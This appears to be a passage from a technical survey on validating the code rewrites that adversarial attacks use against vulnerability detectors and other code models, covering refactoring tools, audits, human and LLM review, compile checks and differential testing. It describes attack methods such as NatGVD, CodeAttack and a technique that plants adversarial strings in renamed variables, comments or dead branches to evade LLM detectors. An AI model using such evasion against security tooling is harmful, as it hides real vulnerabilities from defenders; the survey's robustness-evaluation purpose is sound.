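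In CRefactory, a refactoring counts as correct only if it is correct in every possible configuration. The user has to list the include directories, the conditions to ignore and the combinations that cannot occur. Garrido leaves to future work a formal proof that completing split conditionals preserves behaviour.

CRefactory took 12 seconds to load the Unix program `rm` on a 2.4 GHz processor, 6 minutes to load the kernel's `init/main.c`, and 15 minutes to load the whole `init` directory, which has eight source files. Part of the difficulty comes from macros with several definitions. One kernel statement makes five calls to a macro that has seven possible definitions, which would give 7⁵ = 16,807 combinations. CRefactory reduces these to seven by checking that all five calls use the same macro.

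Liebig and colleagues criticise CRefactory for relying on heuristics to parse conditional directives and to reason about configurations. Their tool, Morpheus, labels each part of the program with a logical formula that describes the variants containing it. In the `global` example, the first declaration has the condition A and the second has ¬A. The use in `foo` exists in both variants, so it links to both declarations, and a renaming must change all three places.

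The same formulas can show whether two declarations collide. Let Φ describe all valid configurations, and let PC(d) be the condition under which declaration d exists. If a renaming gives declarations d and e in one scope the same name, they can collide only if

Φ ∧ PC(d) ∧ PC(e)

has a solution. A standard logic solver can answer this without compiling each variant. Morpheus took less than a second on average for a refactoring in BusyBox, OpenSSL and SQLite. Liebig and colleagues describe it as sound, meaning that it preserves behaviour in all variants, and support this with extensive tests. But its parser must resolve `#include` and `#define` first, because either can change the code in ways that Liebig and colleagues say make a sound and complete syntax tree practically impossible otherwise.

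They also examined 18 refactoring tools. The most widely used ones generally offered only textual search and replace, or worked on a single default variant.

CScout, which Spinellis (2003) describes in *Global Analysis and Transformations in Preprocessed Languages*, groups tokens that have to change together. If a macro `LEN(s)` stands for `((s)->len)` and the program uses it on two kinds of structure, the two `len` fields and the `len` in the macro form one group, and renaming any of them renames all three. Where CRefactory would undo a renaming, CScout can extend it to the whole group, but an attack that has only one function can't change tokens outside that function.

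Overbey, Behrang and Hafiz (2014) proposed *A foundation for refactoring C with macros*. In *Discipline Matters*, Medeiros, Ribeiro and colleagues rewrote preprocessor directives that split statements and tested the changes on more than 36,000 generated programs. They found and fixed a few changes in behaviour, 62% of which came from behaviour that C leaves unspecified. Peng, Kasikci and colleagues (2026) built *Hayroll* to preserve macros and conditional compilation when translating C to Rust. Earlier translators lost both because they ran the preprocessor first.

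For a renaming attack on a complete project, a practical check is to preprocess the original and rewritten files in each configuration of interest and compare their bindings. The check should also reject any renaming of a variable that reaches a macro using `#` or `##`. For an isolated function, a cautious rule is not to rename any variable passed to an unknown function or macro. This rule excludes many variables and still misses macros like `ER1`, which uses a variable that does not appear in the call.

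## Checking rewrites by hand

Even careful rules miss cases, so many researchers also read some of the rewritten programs next to the originals. Reading needs no headers, build system or tests, so it works for isolated functions that nobody can compile or run. It gives stronger evidence when the sample is larger and the reader is more likely to notice a mistake.

### An audit of published tools

Hort and colleagues wanted to know whether a vulnerability detector becomes more accurate when it votes over several versions of the same function. They planned to create those versions with other researchers' rewrites, so they needed the rewrites to work. They found 28 publications with 94 different transformations. The most common was renaming variables, which 25 of the publications used.

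Nineteen publications shared their code. Seven of them handled C or C++, and four of those offered more than one transformation: NatGen, CodeImitator, LimitsOfML4Vuln and RoPGen. From these four repositories, Hort and colleagues took the 39 transformations that suited the C functions in the Devign dataset. They applied each transformation and compared up to 20 of the resulting functions with the originals. If the transformation had changed the semantics of any function, they discarded it and could stop checking.

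They discarded 23 of the 39, and none of the remaining 16 came from NatGen. "Changed semantics" here includes code that no longer compiles, such as the loop variable moved to where a second loop can't access it, so a compiler could have found some of these faults.

The result means that 59% of the transformations had at least one fault, not that 59% of the rewritten programs were wrong. If a transformation fails on a share p of functions, the chance that 20 random results include at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)²⁰:

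| Share of functions on which the transformation fails | Chance of discarding it |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18% |
| 5% | 64% |
| 10% | 88% |
| 20% | 99% |

If each of the 39 transformations failed on 4.4% of functions, we would expect this procedure to discard about 23 of them. It would also discard 23 if 23 transformations failed on every function and the other 16 never failed. Because one bad result was enough to discard a transformation, the audit cannot distinguish these cases.

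The audit shows that a published description of a transformation as "semantics-preserving" is not enough reason to trust it on a new dataset. It does not show that the original studies used faulty programs, because a tool can work on the programs it was built for and still fail on Devign's functions, some of which contain assembly code. CodeImitator, for example, was built to disguise who wrote a program, and some of its transformations need a second file whose style they imitate.

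Many of the 16 rewrites that passed the check make only small changes or can rarely be used. Only four could be applied to every function in Devign's test set, and they change whitespace, comments or dead code. Some of the others could be applied only three times. The two detectors in the study, VulBERTa and PLBART, still changed their answers in 49% of cases under these 16 rewrites. These small fine-tuned models therefore seem unstable even under checked rewrites, although Hort and colleagues acknowledge that those rewrites may contain faults they didn't find.

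### How much a clean sample proves

Suppose a tool gets a share p of its outputs wrong, and a reviewer checks n of them at random. The chance of finding no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Outputs checked, all correct | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
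| 299 | 1% |

When 20 hand-checked rewrites are all correct, the 95% upper bound on the tool's error rate is 14%. A tool with a higher error rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing 20 correct results in a row. The true error rate may well be zero, but a transformation that passed all 20 checks in the audit could still be wrong on one function in ten. For larger samples with no errors, the bound is close to 3 divided by the number of rewrites checked.

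The formula assumes that the sample is random and that the reviewer notices every error. It also applies only to the kind of code that was sampled.

### NatGVD's hundred files

Rath and colleagues checked the output of their attack, NatGVD, in two steps. A script first compiled every rewritten file from Devign with Clang, and none failed. Two of the researchers, each with at least five years of software development experience, then compared 100 randomly selected files with the originals. They found no change in behaviour, which gives an upper bound of 3% on the share of rewritten files whose behaviour changed.

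The Clang result rules out undeclared variables and similar mistakes in those files. But NatGVD rewrites only functions that Clang can parse, so the result doesn't apply to harder functions that Clang can't parse. It also covers only Devign, while two of the five detectors in the study were tested on functions from BigVul.

The 100 files had to cover every type of rewrite. If they were split evenly among NatGVD's seven basic rules, each rule had about 14 files, and the upper bound on a single rule's failure rate would be 19%. The rule that turns `for` loops into `while` loops can go wrong when the body contains `continue`. If one loop in ten has such a `continue`, a random sample of 14 loops has a 23% chance of containing none of them. Random sampling is the right way to estimate how often a tool fails, but it is a poor way to find rare failures, so picking 14 loops that do contain `continue`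 would test this rule better.

A low error rate per file can also be misleading because an attacker gets many tries. To attack the UniXcoder detector, NatGVD produced 28,828 files from 178 vulnerable functions, or about 162 versions of each. The attack succeeds on a function if the detector classifies any version as safe. With an error rate of 3%, the average function would have about five invalid versions. Reviewers would therefore learn more by sampling the files that a detector misclassified as safe, since those determine the success rate.

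### Checking syntax instead of behaviour

Some earlier work, such as *CodeAttack* (Jha and Reddy, 2023), required the new code only to be similar to the old code, rather than equivalent to it. *CodeAttack* targets models that summarise code, repair Java functions or translate between Java and C#. It finds the tokens that most influence a model's output and uses CodeBERT to suggest replacements. It can also insert, delete or replace a single operator, counting brackets and semicolons as operators. Jha and Reddy compare these operator changes to typos.

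Three annotators checked the syntax by eye because the snippets in the datasets could not be compiled. On average, 70% of the C# samples, 60% of the Java samples and 76.19% of the Python samples were syntactically correct. Two attacks designed for ordinary English text did worse, and one of them changed the C# keywords `public override void` to `audiences revoked canceling`.

Jha and Reddy describe the sample as 60 programs "for all three programming languages", which could mean 60 per language or 60 in total. The Python figure suggests a total of 60, because 76.19% is 16 out of 21 and no whole number of verdicts out of 60 or 180 gives that percentage. If the C# figure is 14 out of 20, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%.

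Passing this check also guarantees little. In one C# example, the attack changed the parameter `byte b` to `bytes b`. The line still parses, but it compiles only if the program has a type called `bytes`.

Jha and Reddy reply that their attack concerns how humans understand code, not how it compiles or runs. They draw on a distinction between the formal channel of source code, which is for compilers and interpreters, and the natural channel, which is for people and includes names and comments. In their view, the models they attack mostly use the natural channel.

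This reply works when a person would still give the same answer after the change. Someone who reads `bytes b` will probably recognise a typo and summarise the method as before. People ask for help with code that doesn't compile, so it is useful to know whether a typo ruins a model's summary. The annotators also rated the altered code 4.14 out of 5 on average for ease of understanding.

The reply fails when an edit changes what a careful reader would understand. The attack's rules allow `price - discount` to become `price + discount`, which changes both the correct summary and the correct translation. The reply would be even weaker for vulnerability detection, which Jha and Reddy did not test, because changing `size - 1` to `size + 1` can create a buffer overflow. Their success rates, such as 97.7% against a CodeBERT model that translates between C# and Java, therefore measure sensitivity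 to small edits, some of which change the correct answer. They should not be compared with success rates for valid rewrites.

### What human reviewers miss

Reviewers can overlook a change in behaviour even in a very short program. Gheyi and colleagues give an example from IntelliJ IDEA, a development environment for Java:

```java
if (c)
    System.out.println(x[0]);
else
    System.out.println("ok");
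```

Here `c` is false and the array `x` is empty, so the program prints "ok". IntelliJ moved the whole statement into a new method `g` and replaced it with the call `g(c, x[0])`. Java evaluates the arguments before it enters a method, so the program now reads `x[0]` and throws an exception. The body of the new method looks almost the same as the original code, and the error is in the call. According to Gheyi and colleagues, even experienced IntelliJ developers could not understand the problem from the initial bug report.

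Some evidence also favours human review. *On Preserving the Behavior in Software Refactoring* (2021), a review of the research, describes an experiment by Soares and colleagues in which manual analysis was the most reliable of the approaches they compared. In another study it describes, evaluators read both versions of the code using a tool that highlights differences, and discussed disagreements until they agreed. But manual analysis can still miss errors even if it is the most reliable method compared, and the agreed judgements don't show how often the evaluators first disagreed.

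Missed errors weaken the bound for a clean sample. If reviewers notice only a share s of the errors, the upper bound becomes

(1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / s.

For 100 files and reviewers who notice half of all errors, it rises from 3% to 6%. Researchers could measure the share of errors that reviewers notice by secretly adding rewrites they know are faulty. Neither Hort and colleagues nor Rath and colleagues report doing this.

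Reviews are also less reliable when authors check their own output. Rath and colleagues consider rewriting loops safe if side effects stay in order, and a reviewer who shares that view has little reason to look for a `continue`. Hort and colleagues checked other people's tools and found many faults, while Rath and colleagues checked their own and found none. The two results are not directly comparable, since NatGVD checks each place before it applies a rule, but an outside reviewer would have made its clean result more convincing.

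Several studies recruit outside reviewers to judge whether code looks natural, but not whether it is equivalent. Rath and colleagues asked ten participants about naturalness and judged equivalence themselves. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing* (2024), five professional developers rated each transformation. They considered only 58.8% natural and disagreed about roughly a fifth. Naturalness is partly a matter of taste, but if two reviewers agree on what counts as behaviour and still disagree about equivalence, at least one of them is wrong and the program deserves a closer look.

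### Language models as judges

Language models can review far more programs than people can, but what they check depends on the prompt. In their naturalness prompt, Mu and colleagues told GPT-4 that only identifier names had changed and didn't ask whether the program still behaved the same way. They also trained a smaller model to give the same scores, from 1 to 5. Its naturalness scores, which don't measure whether behavior is preserved, matched those of six outside programmers exactly in 65% of cases and to within one point in 95%.

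Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *EquiBench*, tested equivalence directly. They gave 17 models 2,400 pairs of programs, half of them equivalent, so guessing would score 50%. The best model overall, OpenAI's o3-mini, was right 78.0% of the time. The results for two kinds of pair are especially relevant to adversarial rewrites:

| Kind of pair | Best model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Python programs with renamed variables | DeepSeek-R1 | 91.5% |
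| C programs with either dead or live code removed | o3-mini | 68.8% |

The C programs were long, averaging 541 lines. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so current models would probably do better.

The models also tended to judge programs not equivalent when they looked very different. On pairs of GPU programs, o3-mini recognised 90.5% of the pairs that were not equivalent but only 27.5% of those that were. Rejecting equivalent programs is the safer mistake for a validity check, but it would make a confirmed ASR too low. The same model also made the opposite mistake, judging programs equivalent after Li and colleagues removed a call that synchronises parallel threads. It corrected its answer after a hint about the missing call.

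GPT-5.4 reached 93.8% accuracy on the refactoring bugs collected by Gheyi and colleagues. This is more encouraging, particularly since the model ran with no extra reasoning, but the figure doesn't account for false alarms, which matter when most rewrites are valid. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 rewrites are invalid, and a judge catches 93.8% of those but also rejects 10% of the valid ones. It would reject about 47 invalid rewrites and 95 valid ones, so about two-thirds of its rejections would be wrong.

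Gheyi and colleagues' method offers a way around this problem. When the model reported a change in behaviour, its answer counted as correct only if it also wrote a test that passed on one version and failed on the other. Researchers can use the same rule to discard false alarms, and a compiler can check any claim that the code no longer compiles. In the example, the remaining errors would be the three invalid rewrites that the judge missed. A verdict of "equivalent" has no such evidence to support it. The programs in this dataset also averaged only 11 lines, and the method requires code that can run, which excludes many of the isolated functions for which researchers turned to manual review.

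## Parsing and compiling as checks

An attack can produce tens of thousands of rewritten functions, too many for a reviewer to compare with their originals, but a parser or compiler can check them all by the same rules. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Code Comment Generation* (2021) reports a "valid rate", the percentage of adversarial examples that compile, and multiplies it by the relative drop in comment quality to get an overall success rate. The strength of a valid rate as evidence depends on which compilation steps ran and how much of the program the compiler had.

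### From the parser to the linker

The earlier distinction between parsing and compiling leaves out some of the steps in building a C program. After the parser accepts the program's syntax, the type checker looks up every name and checks that the types are compatible. GCC's `-fsyntax-only` option stops after type checking, so it checks more than syntax. A full compilation then produces machine code for each source file separately. Finally, the linker combines the compiled files and libraries, and looks for a definition of every function and global variable that the program uses.

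| Line in a C function | First step that rejects it |
|---|---|
| `int n = (3 + 4;` | parser |
| `string s = "ready";` | type checker |
| `asm("bswp %0" : "+r"(v));`, with `bswap` misspelt | full compilation |
| `n = measure(s);`, where a header declares `measure` but no file defines it | linker |
| `n = n - 1;` in place of `n = n + 1;` | none |

In C, the linker matches functions by name only. If a rewrite changes a function's parameter from `int` to `double` while another file still declares it as `int`, both files compile and the program links, but the call passes the wrong kind of value. The C++ linker would usually catch this, because C++ compilers include the parameter types in the names it matches.

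The second row of the table resembles a published example. Yang and colleagues compare their attack HogVul with an older one called DIP, which inserts dead code and which they describe as keeping programs compilable. In the example they print, DIP adds this line to a C function from the Linux kernel:

```c
string m_2 = "if (unlikely(err)) m->count = 0;";
```

A parser accepts the line because an unfamiliar word in that position could be a type name. C has no built-in type called `string`, so a C compiler rejects the line unless a header defines one. Yang and colleagues also name compilability as a goal for HogVul but report no compile check. A later paper, *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, nevertheless credits HogVul with "compilation guarantees".

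### Why isolated functions do not compile

Many studies stop at a parse check because their data leaves them little choice. This function could come from any network program:

```c
static int check_len(pkt_t *p, u32 n) {
    if (n > PKT_MAX) return log_drop(p, n);
    return 0;
}
```

The function parses without errors, but to compile it GCC needs the types `pkt_t` and `u32`, the constant `PKT_MAX` and a declaration of `log_drop`, all of which are elsewhere in the project. GCC therefore rejects both the original and the rewritten function, so the failure can't be used to judge the rewrite. According to *The FormAI Dataset* (2023), this problem affects BigVul, Draper, Devign, ReVeal and DiverseVul, five widely used collections of functions from open-source programs.

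Some functions are also damaged. Programmers often put a function's return type on a separate line above its name, and *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (2023) explains that extraction tools commonly lose the type because they start at the line with the name. The same study found a few functions in BigVul and Devign that end early, with lines of working code missing.

These faults can cause most compile failures. Nepal, Aryal and colleagues (2026), in *Metrics Failure in LLM-Based Code Vulnerability Repair*, asked three code models with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters to repair 203 vulnerable functions from BigVul. They attribute about 64% of the compile failures to missing project context and faults in the dataset, and the rest to the models. Missing return types caused 15% to 19% of all failures, and in at least 96% of those cases the type was already missing from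 the BigVul entry.

A perfect compile rate on such data therefore needs explaining. Rath and colleagues obtained one on Devign, which *The FormAI Dataset* lists as non-compilable. Both can be right if the compile script supplied the missing declarations or handled only functions that need none. These two cases support different conclusions, so a compile rate means little unless readers know which headers and compiler options were used and how the functions were selected.

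### A parse check that allows for missing context

The 2026 paper that credits HogVul with compilation guarantees, by Sun, Oprea and Wong, describes its own validation in unusual detail. Sun and colleagues attacked vulnerability detectors on 5,000 C and C++ functions from PrimeVul, BigVul and DiverseVul. The attack places an adversarial string in one of five positions: as the new name of a variable, in a comment, in the name of an unused macro, in an inactive `#ifdef` block, or in a branch under `if (0)`. They validated the results in three tiers:

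1. The first tier applies rules specific to each kind of change. For renaming, the new name has to be a legal identifier, replace the old one consistently, and not conflict with an existing local or global variable, which includes a check for shadowing. Comment delimiters and preprocessor directives have to balance, and the condition on a dead branch has to be false.
2. The second tier parses both versions with Tree-sitter and compares the number of errors.
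3. The third tier runs `gcc -fsyntax-only` on a smaller set of functions, with six standard headers added: `stdio.h`, `stdlib.h`, `string.h`, `stdint.h`, `stddef.h` and `stdbool.h`.

When Tree-sitter cannot make sense of a stretch of text, it marks the place with an error node in the syntax tree and carries on. Write E(P) for the number of error nodes in program P. A rewrite that turns P into P′ passes the second tier if

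E(P′) ≤ E(P).

The comparison allows for errors already in the original code. Linux functions, for instance, often contain macros such as `__init` between the return type and the name, which can confuse a parser that doesn't have the macro's definition. Requiring zero errors would exclude these functions even if the rewrite added none.

But a count doesn't record where the errors are, so a rewrite can remove one error and introduce another without changing it. Deleting an entire function body would also pass the check. A new syntax error inside code that Tree-sitter has already marked as an error may not raise the count.

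Tree-sitter also accepts some text that is not legal C, because it was designed for editors, where code is often unfinished. The `#ifdef` attack places the call `benign_log("...");` above the function, outside any function body, where Tree-sitter accepts a statement that a C compiler would reject. The rewritten code compiles only because the preprocessor removes the call when `DEBUG_MODE` is undefined. Sun and colleagues checked that none of the 5,000 functions mentions `DEBUG_MODE`, but the debug builds discussed earlier could still define it.

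For renaming, a parser allows a much stricter test with almost no extra work. The two syntax trees should have the same shape, and their text should differ only at occurrences of the renamed variable.

### Where the renamed functions failed

The table shows the share of functions that passed each tier for CodeAstra, a detector with 7 billion parameters. The first two columns of results cover the 3,454 functions in the full benchmark that CodeAstra correctly flagged as vulnerable. The last column covers 1,434 correctly flagged functions that compiled before the attack.

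| Change | Rules | Tree-sitter | GCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming | 100.0% | 98.2% | 90.9% |
| Comment | 99.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| `#ifdef` block | 99.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Unused macro | 99.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Dead branch | 98.0% | 99.5% | 100.0% |

Renaming had the highest pass rate of the transformations under Tree-sitter's parse check and the lowest under GCC's compile check. Sun and colleagues report similar Tree-sitter pass rates for renaming with the other two detectors, 98.0% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and 98.6% for Llama3.1-8B. GCC accepted 1,303 of the 1,434 renamed functions, so they failed the compile check about five times as often as the parse check.

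Sun and colleagues attribute the other 131 failures to the header clashes described earlier. The new name can't have caused these clashes, because the attack gives every renamed variable the same fixed name. If that name clashed with a header, all 1,434 functions would have failed.

The fault more likely lies in the text that the attack replaced. The paper's appendix gives the renaming step as `code.replace(v, [TRIGGER])`, which in Python replaces every matching run of characters, including those inside longer names. Consider this function:

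```c
void clear(char *dst, size_t size) {
    memset(dst, 0, size);
}
```

Replacing `size` with `q7` gives

```c
void clear(char *dst, q7_t q7) {
    memset(dst, 0, q7);
}
```

Tree-sitter accepts `q7_t` as a type name, but GCC rejects it because no such type exists. Compilation would also fail if the detector identified `size_t` itself as the vulnerable variable and the attack replaced it.

The parse failures also suggest that the renaming was done by plain text replacement. A correct renaming only swaps identifiers, so it should not change the shape of the syntax tree, yet about 62 of CodeAstra's 3,454 functions gained new errors. Replacing every `i` in the text to rename the variable `i` would explain some of them, since it also changes the keyword `if`. The appendix line may be shorthand for more careful code, but a careful renaming should not have produced these errors.

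If this explanation is right, the rules passed every renaming because they checked the new name and its possible conflicts, but the mistakes were in choosing which text to replace.

### What the 1,434 functions can show

The compile check covers only part of the study. The main results, for all 5,000 functions and six detectors, rely on the parse check. Sun and colleagues argue that the compile results apply to the rest of the study because the same strings went into every function. This argument is reasonable for comments and unused macros, where the surrounding code hardly matters, but weaker for renaming, where whether the code compiles depends on the names in each function.

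Sun and colleagues started with 2,000 vulnerable functions from PrimeVul and verified that all of them compiled with the six headers. Only the 1,434 that CodeAstra correctly flagged went on to the attack. In their list of limitations, they describe the other 566 (28.3%) as functions that need project-specific headers. But by the paper's own account those functions had all compiled, and they were left out because CodeAstra failed to detect them.

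Leaving out undetected functions is correct for an attack success rate. But the mistaken explanation could lead readers to think that more than 70% of the functions don't need project headers. Functions that need such headers never entered the sample of 2,000, so the 28.3% doesn't measure how common they are.

The compiler options leave another gap. Sun and colleagues ran GCC with `-Wno-implicit-function-declaration`, which lets a C function call another that has no declaration. Isolated functions often need this because their helpers are missing. Now suppose an attack replaces `len` with `q7` in this line:

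```c
size_t len = strlen(s);
```

The result is `size_t q7 = strq7(s);`. GCC accepts it under these options, since `strq7` might be defined elsewhere. The missing definition would cause an error at link time, but `-fsyntax-only` stops before linking. Some of the 1,303 renamed functions that passed may therefore call functions that don't exist. Without a declaration, the compiler also can't check a call's arguments, so it would not detect a rewrite that swapped a pointer and a length.

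The first version of the paper had "Semantics-Preserving" in its title, and the later one has "Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving", which describes the evidence better. Sun and colleagues now define their edits by the Tree-sitter and GCC checks and add that "formal runtime-equivalence is not asserted". The appendix still describes the perfect compile results as "compiler-verified proof of semantics-preservation by construction", although GCC verified only that the code compiles. Adding a comment should leave behaviour unchanged because C compilers discard comments.

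A full compilation could test that argument. Without debugging information, a C compiler normally produces identical machine code when only a comment, an unused macro or the name of a local variable has changed. If the two compiled files match byte for byte, the functions behave alike under that compiler and those options. GCC can compile a single function without linking it. The faulty `strlen` renaming would appear as a difference between the files, because a compiled file lists the outside functions it needs.

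### Supplying the missing context

For functions that do need project headers, researchers can write substitutes. Nepal and colleagues automated this with a tool that adds stubs, which are minimal declarations that stand in for the missing ones. It works in a loop:

1. Put standard headers and common type names, such as `u32`, in front of the function.
2. Run GCC, or G++ for C++ code, with `-fsyntax-only`. If there are no errors, accept the function.
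3. Collect the names that the error messages report as missing. If the errors have some other cause, reject the function.
4. Write a stub for each missing name, remove any that conflict with existing declarations, and return to step 2, up to a fixed number of rounds.

For `check_len`, the tool would declare `log_drop` as `int log_drop(...);`, a function that accepts any arguments. `PKT_MAX` would become an integer variable, and `pkt_t` a pointer to a general-purpose structure that gains fields as the code uses them. Even with these substitutes, the function would not compile if it contained the label `case PKT_MAX:`, because C requires a constant there.

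Nepal and colleagues built this tool to judge repairs. Used unchanged on rewrites, it would hide some of the errors that a compile check is supposed to find. Take a renaming from `n` to `k` that misses one use:

```c
int twice(int k) {
    return k + n;
}
```

GCC reports that `n` is undeclared, so the tool declares an integer `n` and accepts the function. Generating the stubs from the original function and keeping them fixed prevents this. If the rewritten function needs a name that the original didn't, the rewrite caused the error. The Tree-sitter comparison uses the same idea.

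Even with the same stubs, the result depends on the compiler's settings. When Nepal and colleagues changed only the option that selects the C or C++ standard, 1.8 to 2.7 times as many of the same repairs compiled, and every repair that had compiled before still did. The standards differ in ways that affect isolated functions. For example, the 1989 C standard allows a function to omit its return type, and `int log_drop(...);` has been legal C only since the 2023 standard.

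Compilation is also a poor target for a search. Nepal and colleagues fed compiler errors back to a model so it could retry its repairs. More repairs compiled, but they became less similar to the developers' fixes, and some just deleted code or left a placeholder. An attack that generates rewrites with a language model and keeps whatever compiles could end up with the same kinds of rewrites.

Datasets of complete programs avoid the need for stubs. *The FormAI Dataset* names two, SARD and Juliet, whose programs generally contain a vulnerable function, a repaired version of it and a `main` function that calls both. Duan and colleagues used Juliet for their checks. They traced each function to its source file by path and name, replaced only that function, and built the program with its original settings. Between 87.80% and 88.29% of the eligible cases could be traced, compiled and run with a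 reliable result. Duan and colleagues excluded the rest from their calculations. As worded, this rule would also exclude cases where the rewrite itself broke the build.

Juliet's programs are synthetic, so they contain few of the project-specific macros and types that make rewriting real C code risky. Rebuilding a real project, as Zhu and colleagues did, tests a rewrite against those macros and types and also runs the linker. But it takes much more work per function, since every project has its own dependencies and build system. Nepal and colleagues consider it currently impractical to build an executable test setup for each of the thousands of functions in datasets like BigVul.

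## Running the rewritten program and proving equivalence

A rewritten program can compile and still behave differently, for example if `n = n + 1;` has become `n = n - 1;`. Checking whether a rewrite has changed what a program does requires running both versions or reasoning about every possible run. Running them is more common, and the simplest way is to use a test suite, a list of inputs with the expected result for each.

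### A wrong rewrite that passes its tests

This C function is meant to report whether a number is odd:

```c
int odd(int n) {
    if (n % 2 == 1) return 1;
    return 0;
}
```

Suppose an attack replaces the condition with `n & 1`, which extracts the last binary digit of `n`, and the test suite contains the first four inputs below.

| Input | Original returns | Rewrite returns | In the test suite |
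|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| −3 | 0 | 1 | no |

In C, `-3 % 2` is −1, so the original returns 0 for every negative odd number. The rewrite passes all four tests but fixes this bug. If the model was asked whether the function contains a bug, the correct answer has changed from yes to no.

The four tests run every line and take both branches, so a coverage report would show 100%, but faulty code can follow the same paths as correct code and produce wrong results that no test checks for. *SWE-ABS* (2026), which strengthens the tests used to grade software patches, describes this problem and addresses it by having a language model write subtly faulty patches that pass the existing tests. These patches show where the tests are weak.

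Tests can also reject a valid rewrite. *Functionally Equivalent or Not?* (2026) points out that a correct alternative can fail because a test depends on an implementation detail.

If the original program has a bug, passing more tests can mean that the rewrite changed the program's behavior. *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (2026) applies 40 kinds of semantics-preserving rewrite to buggy programs, and each result should fail the same tests as the original. A test asserting that `odd(-3)` is 1 exposes the change in the example above because the original fails it and the rewrite passes.

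### AdvCodeGen's unit tests

The functions that Jung and colleagues attacked came from BigVul and Devign, which have no unit tests, so their tool only checked that the rewritten code parsed. To estimate how often the rewrites go wrong, they turned to HumanEval-X, a benchmark of programming problems with reference solutions and tests. Of its 164 C++ solutions, 160 compiled and passed their tests to begin with. Jung and colleagues put these 160 through one to four rewriting steps:

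| Rewriting steps | Compiled | Passed the tests | Compiled but failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 160 | 0 |
| 2 | 157 | 147 | 10 |
| 3 | 152 | 145 | 7 |
| 4 | 153 | 149 | 4 |

After two or more steps, 462 variants compiled, and 21 of them (4.5%) failed their tests. A compile check would have accepted all 21.

Jung and colleagues report an average pass rate of 91.88%, which excludes the first of the four steps. Including that step raises the average to 93.9%. Their average compile rate of 97.19% includes the first step, so it is not comparable with the 91.88% pass rate.

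More programs passed after the fourth step than after the third. If each step started from the previous step's output, at least four failing programs must have passed again after another rewrite. Jung and colleagues suggest that some combinations of rewrites compensate for each other. GPT-4o-mini may also have repaired some errors while making the next change, since it was instructed to keep all tests passing. Either way, a program that passes after the fourth step may have failed after an earlier one.

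The 160 passes out of 160 after one step are good evidence for programs of this kind. By the formula for clean samples, the 95% upper bound on the test failure rate is 1.9%. But HumanEval-X solutions are short, self-contained exercises that rarely contain the cleanup jumps, project macros and pointer code found in BigVul. The tool also picks its rules at random, so a rule that applies to few such programs may have had little or no testing.

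Some newer work tests the rewritten programs before giving them to the model. *Kaizen* (2026), which tests how well language models translate scientific software, applies 15 kinds of rewrite and uses a changed program only if it compiles and passes the developers' own tests. This order is better because a rewrite that fails its tests never enters the results.

### How much existing tests miss

In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) measured how many wrong changes get past a benchmark's tests. They prompted six language models, including GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5, to simplify or speed up Python programs. They ran the original and new versions on 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs and compared the outputs. Depending on the model, 19% to 35% of the new programs behaved differently from the originals.

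| Benchmark | Average tests per problem | Programs that behaved differently | Of these, passed every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.7 | 333 | 69 (20.7%) |
| MBPP | 3.0 | 194 | 42 (21.6%) |
| APPS | 21.2 | 406 | 91 (22.4%) |

APPS has about seven times as many tests per problem as MBPP, but its tests missed a slightly larger share of the wrong programs. Dristi and Dwyer suggest that the extra tests may mostly repeat the same execution paths. APPS programs are also more complex, so the comparison does not show that extra tests are useless.

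Across the three benchmarks, 202 of the 933 wrong programs passed their tests. If every program that matched the original under fuzzing also passed, about 7% of the passing programs were wrong. Small adversarial rewrites probably produce wrong programs less often than these broader changes, but passing a test suite that misses about a fifth of wrong programs doesn't establish that a given rewrite is valid.

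Researchers have known about this weakness for some time. Maveli and colleagues describe EvalPlus, a 2023 project that generated many additional test inputs for HumanEval. They built their benchmark from MBPP programs and used MBPP's unit tests to check whether each rewrite had the intended effect.

In *SCRBench*, Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues (2026) also start from MBPP, and use rewritten programs to test whether language models can recognise and explain changes in behaviour. Before generating the rewrites, they add an edge-case test to eight of the 420 programs because the existing tests would miss some changes. They label a rewrite as preserving if it passes all tests and as altering if it fails at least one.

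The second label is much safer than the first, because a failed test shows that the behaviour has changed, while a pass covers only the inputs in the suite. For example, their rule turns a Python loop over `range(n)` into a `while` loop. Python fixes the number of iterations before a `for` loop starts, so a `while` loop with the condition `i < n` behaves differently if the loop body changes `n`. In that case, the label is right only if the tests expose the difference.

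### Running both versions on generated inputs

Differential testing does not need expected results. It runs both versions on the same inputs and compares what they do, so it can use as many inputs as time allows. Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *DIFUZZI*, automate this for Python and Java:

1. A language model writes a generator that turns random bytes into sensible inputs. For a binary search, it produces sorted lists of distinct integers and a target that is sometimes in the list.
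2. The tool tries the generator on 100 random byte sequences and checks that the original program finishes normally on each input. If something fails, the model gets the error messages and tries again, with at most three attempts in total.
3. A fuzzer mutates the bytes, guided by which parts of the two programs each input reaches. The tool runs both versions and compares the results until it has used 1,000 distinct inputs or 60 seconds.

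Random testing would quickly find the fault in `odd`. A random 32-bit integer is negative and odd one time in four, so 20 random inputs would all miss the fault only 0.3% of the time. But if the generator produces only non-negative numbers, the tests will never find it.

Some faults are much harder to trigger. If a rewrite changes `n > 65535` to `n >= 65535`, the two versions differ on a single value. A thousand uniformly random 32-bit inputs have about one chance in four million of including it, and measuring coverage helps little because other values already reach both branches.

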